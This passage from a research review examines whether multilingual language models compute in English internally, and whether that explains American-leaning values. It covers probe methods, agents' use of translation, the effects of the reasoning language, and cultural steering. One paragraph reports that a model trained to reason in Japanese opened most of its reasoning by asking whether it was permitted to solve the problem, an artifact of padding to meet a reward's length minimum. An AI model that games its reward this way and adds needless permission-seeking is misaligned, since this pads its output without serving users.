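They compared the logit lens with two other probes. The tuned lens adds a small correction, learned separately for each layer, before it reads out a word. The geometry probe reads no words. For each layer, the team recorded hidden states from up to 100 prompts in each language and fitted a bell-shaped cloud to each language's states. For a new hidden state *h*, the probe then calculates:

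probability of a language = density of its cloud at *h* ÷ sum of the densities of all clouds at *h*

The main comparison used 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages. For the two lenses, a language identifier labeled short continuations generated from the middle layers.

| Probe | What it uses | Result in the later layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Words read directly from the state | Most English | Middle layers may not suit the final read-out step |
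| Tuned lens | Words read after a learned correction | Mostly the language of the question | It learns to predict the final output, which can hide an English phase |
| Geometry probe | Position among the language clouds | More of the question's language and less English than the logit lens | It may respond to script or wording |

The logit lens and the geometry probe differed especially widely for Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a strong English signal while the geometry probe already favoured the language of the question. The two agreed better on average for Apertus, but when the geometry probe placed Apertus's states in a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English. Part of the English signal in the logit lens results therefore comes from how the method works.

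The geometry probe showed languages mixing in earlier layers, whereas the word-based results changed mostly in late layers. Switching between science and arts questions made little difference. For Apertus and the American model OLMo 2, which both have public checkpoints, the team repeated the test at ten points in pretraining. The probes rarely agreed on the dominant language at any of these points.

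None of this shows that the geometry probe is right, since there is no known true answer to compare it with. A developer who says that a model "thinks in Korean" should therefore name the probe used and report results from at least one other probe.

Interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether a hidden state affects the output. In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined patching with the logit lens, and both methods pointed to a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the combined probability of common English words such as articles and prepositions rose from 0.012 after layer 16 to 0.47 after layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Russian and Chinese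 script stayed rare until layer 24. At least some models therefore have an English phase, although the logit lens can exaggerate it.

### Agents that translate before they act

A model's visible steps offer another kind of evidence. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose from a small set of tools, including one called Translate. The researchers recorded the choices without running the tools, so they measured only the models' plans.

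They compared the sequences of actions using this ratio:

retention = agreement between runs in different languages ÷ agreement between runs in the same language

For example, if two Hindi runs agree 90 percent of the time and a Hindi run agrees with an English one 65 percent of the time, retention is 72 percent. When the researchers turned off random sampling, the four largest models that reliably followed the format, including India's Sarvam-M, retained 71 to 73 percent.

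Translate was the most-used tool on all five public benchmarks, and about 99 percent of the reasoning text was in basic Latin characters even when the question was in Hindi. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing Translate in one experiment and requiring it as the first step in another.

Removing it at first seemed to make the models more consistent across languages, but removal also shortened the sequences, and short sequences agree more easily. After a correction for length, agreement fell on four of the six benchmarks for the three models that translated most, and on one of six for Sarvam-M, which translated least. This evidence is fairly weak because two ways of correcting for length gave opposite overall results for two of the models.

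Requiring the models to translate first had a clearer effect. It increased agreement on five benchmarks for Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 3, on three for Llama 4, and on two for Alibaba's Qwen3, which already translated first in 84 percent of its non-English runs. The researchers had predicted the results for two of these models from how often those models translated without being told to.

They also told Gemma and Sarvam-M to reason in the language of the task. On questions in non-Latin scripts, Gemma used such a script anywhere in its reasoning in 0.79 percent of runs, and Sarvam-M did so in 0.08 percent. The required format used English labels such as "Thought" and "Action", which may have encouraged English. Still, Sarvam-M, which was tuned for India, almost never reasoned in an Indian language when asked to. If a public agency used such an assistant, officials who read only Hindi could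 not check its reasoning. The test did not directly measure what advice the assistant would give on a marriage.

### What happens when a model reasons in another language

Developers can also change the language a model reasons in by writing the first few words of the reasoning in the desired language and letting the model continue. This usually works, but it can make the answers worse. In *MET* (2026), forcing a small Qwen model to reason in the user's language lowered its moral reasoning scores by an average of 2.17 points.

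English isn't always the best language for a model to reason in. Takase and Honda gave an LLM-jp model school mathematics problems in 11 languages. It averaged 49.2 percent when it reasoned in Japanese and 43.7 percent when it reasoned in English. A Llama-based Swallow model did better reasoning in English than in Chinese. The best language seems to be one that was common in pretraining.

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained CAT-Thinking, a version of Swallow, to reason in Japanese, and it did so on every test question, including those in English. The same method failed on Alibaba's original Qwen 3, which used Japanese in only 6 of 192 samples after 15,000 training steps. Swallow's extra Japanese pretraining therefore gave it an ability that training with rewards alone could not produce.

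The table compares the three related models on Japanese judgments. The morality tests ask whether behaviour in everyday situations is acceptable.

| Test, percent correct | Qwen 3 8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Morality questions by English speakers, in Japanese translation | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Cultural bias in Japan (Jubaku) | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

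Training the model to reason in Japanese lowered all three scores. Jinnai attributes this to the training material, which was mostly mathematics, code and logic and may have weakened social judgment in general. Swallow also reasoned partly in Japanese, so the experiment does not cleanly compare the two languages.

The gap between Qwen and Swallow is more interesting for a national project. Swallow scored 17.5 points higher on Japanese morality but only 3 points higher on the translated questions from English speakers. Its training for Japanese apparently improved its judgment of what Japanese people find acceptable, even though it still often reasoned in English. The test has been public since 2023, so Swallow may have seen some of it in training, and the scores don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages.

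Reasoning in Japanese also does not guarantee a Japanese way of thinking. CAT-Thinking began 85 percent of its reasoning texts by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this apparent deference to the training, which gave no reward for reasoning shorter than ten tokens and so made the question an easy way to reach the minimum.

*x1* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of local-language reasoning. Its models, trained to reason in the language associated with a culture, recalled fewer cultural facts than the models they came from, but the facts they did recall were more accurate. However, *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) reports that models express everyday knowledge about Arab, Chinese and Japanese life best in English. The language a model reasons in affects how well it can use its knowledge, but knowledge of a culture can still be expressed in English.

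### More varied answers

The language of reasoning also affects how much a model's answers vary. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had four models answer each open-ended question 15 times. They set the language of reasoning but always asked for the final answer in English. When Qwen3 8B reasoned in English, 28.6 percent of its answers were distinct from one another. The average for the other 14 languages was 36.0 percent, and the figure was 43.7 percent when the model used a different language each time. The quality of the answers fell only slightly. Answers varied more when the language of reasoning had hidden states further from those of English.

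Mixing languages also spread out the answers to World Values Survey questions. On a scale where 100 means a model chooses all options equally often, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 40.0 to 59.0. Asking the model for varied answers raised its score to 52.7, and for the larger Qwen3 32B this request worked better than mixing languages.

This variety could help someone who wants several views on a problem, but it does not show that reasoning in Hebrew produces Israeli views. A model that answered at random would score close to 100, and Xu and Zhang did not compare the answers with those of any population.

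### From English computation to American values

For English-like computation to explain why a model expresses American values, the English signal can't just be an artifact of the probe. The hidden states must carry assumptions typical of English-speaking societies, not just English words for shared concepts. Those assumptions must also reach the final answer, and changing the hidden states must change the values the answer expresses.

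The most direct evidence that a model's internal language brings cultural content with it comes from Zhong and colleagues, who asked models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools usually start, before its last layers produced the correct answer, April. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's.

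This is one example from a small set of questions. Schools in China and much of Europe also start in September, so the middle layers may have held the most common answer worldwide rather than a specifically American one. The final answer was right. Questions about values may be more vulnerable, because the last layers have no correct fact to retrieve. If the middle layers favour putting a career before caring for a parent, nothing obvious would correct that preference.

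Other evidence suggests that language and content are partly separate. Zhong and colleagues took 30 English-Japanese word pairs in Swallow and calculated the average change in the hidden states between layers 26 and 40. Adding this change to a middle-layer state changed the most probable word from English to its Japanese equivalent. Most of the change was in a few dimensions, and the meaning stayed the same. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), 56.7 percent of the units associated with a culture were not associated with its language. The remaining overlap is large enough that changing the language could still affect the cultural content.

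Models also seem to represent cultures separately from language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) used patching to find where an answer becomes specific to a country. This happened in the same middle layers whether the prompt named the culture or only used its language, but the effect was weaker with language alone. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found internal features for particular nationalities. When a prompt named no country, the model's output favoured a few of 22 countries, and Egypt, South Korea and Turkey were rarely the default. A model can therefore default to the wrong culture for a Korean user for reasons that have little to do with computing in English.

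Changing the language doesn't reliably change a model's values in the expected direction. Haslett and colleagues describe a study in which American and French models rated moral purity as more important in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. Western bias in models usually shows up as low purity ratings, so the "thinks in English" explanation predicts the opposite.

Instruction tuning also makes it harder to explain a model's values mainly by English-like computation. If that explanation were right, the values and the latent language should change together. Assistant training appears to have a strong effect on values, but Bayazit and colleagues found little systematic change in the latent language after instruction tuning. They had expected it to become more English, since most instruction data is English. Instruction tuning may still put different content into the same English-like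 states.

The resemblance to English may also be harmless in many tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that the hidden states of models built on a Chinese base model from Alibaba followed a similar, English-like path when solving mathematics problems in 11 languages. This path and Chinese models' American-looking answers about divorce could both come from the same large body of English training text, without the path causing the answers.

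None of these studies changes the latent language and then compares the model's values with those of a population. A team could do this with Swallow by shifting its middle-layer states from English towards Japanese while it answers survey questions and requests for advice in Japanese. It would also need to apply random shifts of the same size, to check that any change in the answers did not come from disrupting the model. If only the Japanese shift brought the answers closer to those of Japanese respondents, that would be the first real support for the "thinks in English" explanation. The team could then shift the features for Japanese culture without changing the language, to see which shift has the larger effect. Swallow's weights are public, and each run by Bayazit and colleagues took between one and six hours on a single processor, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.
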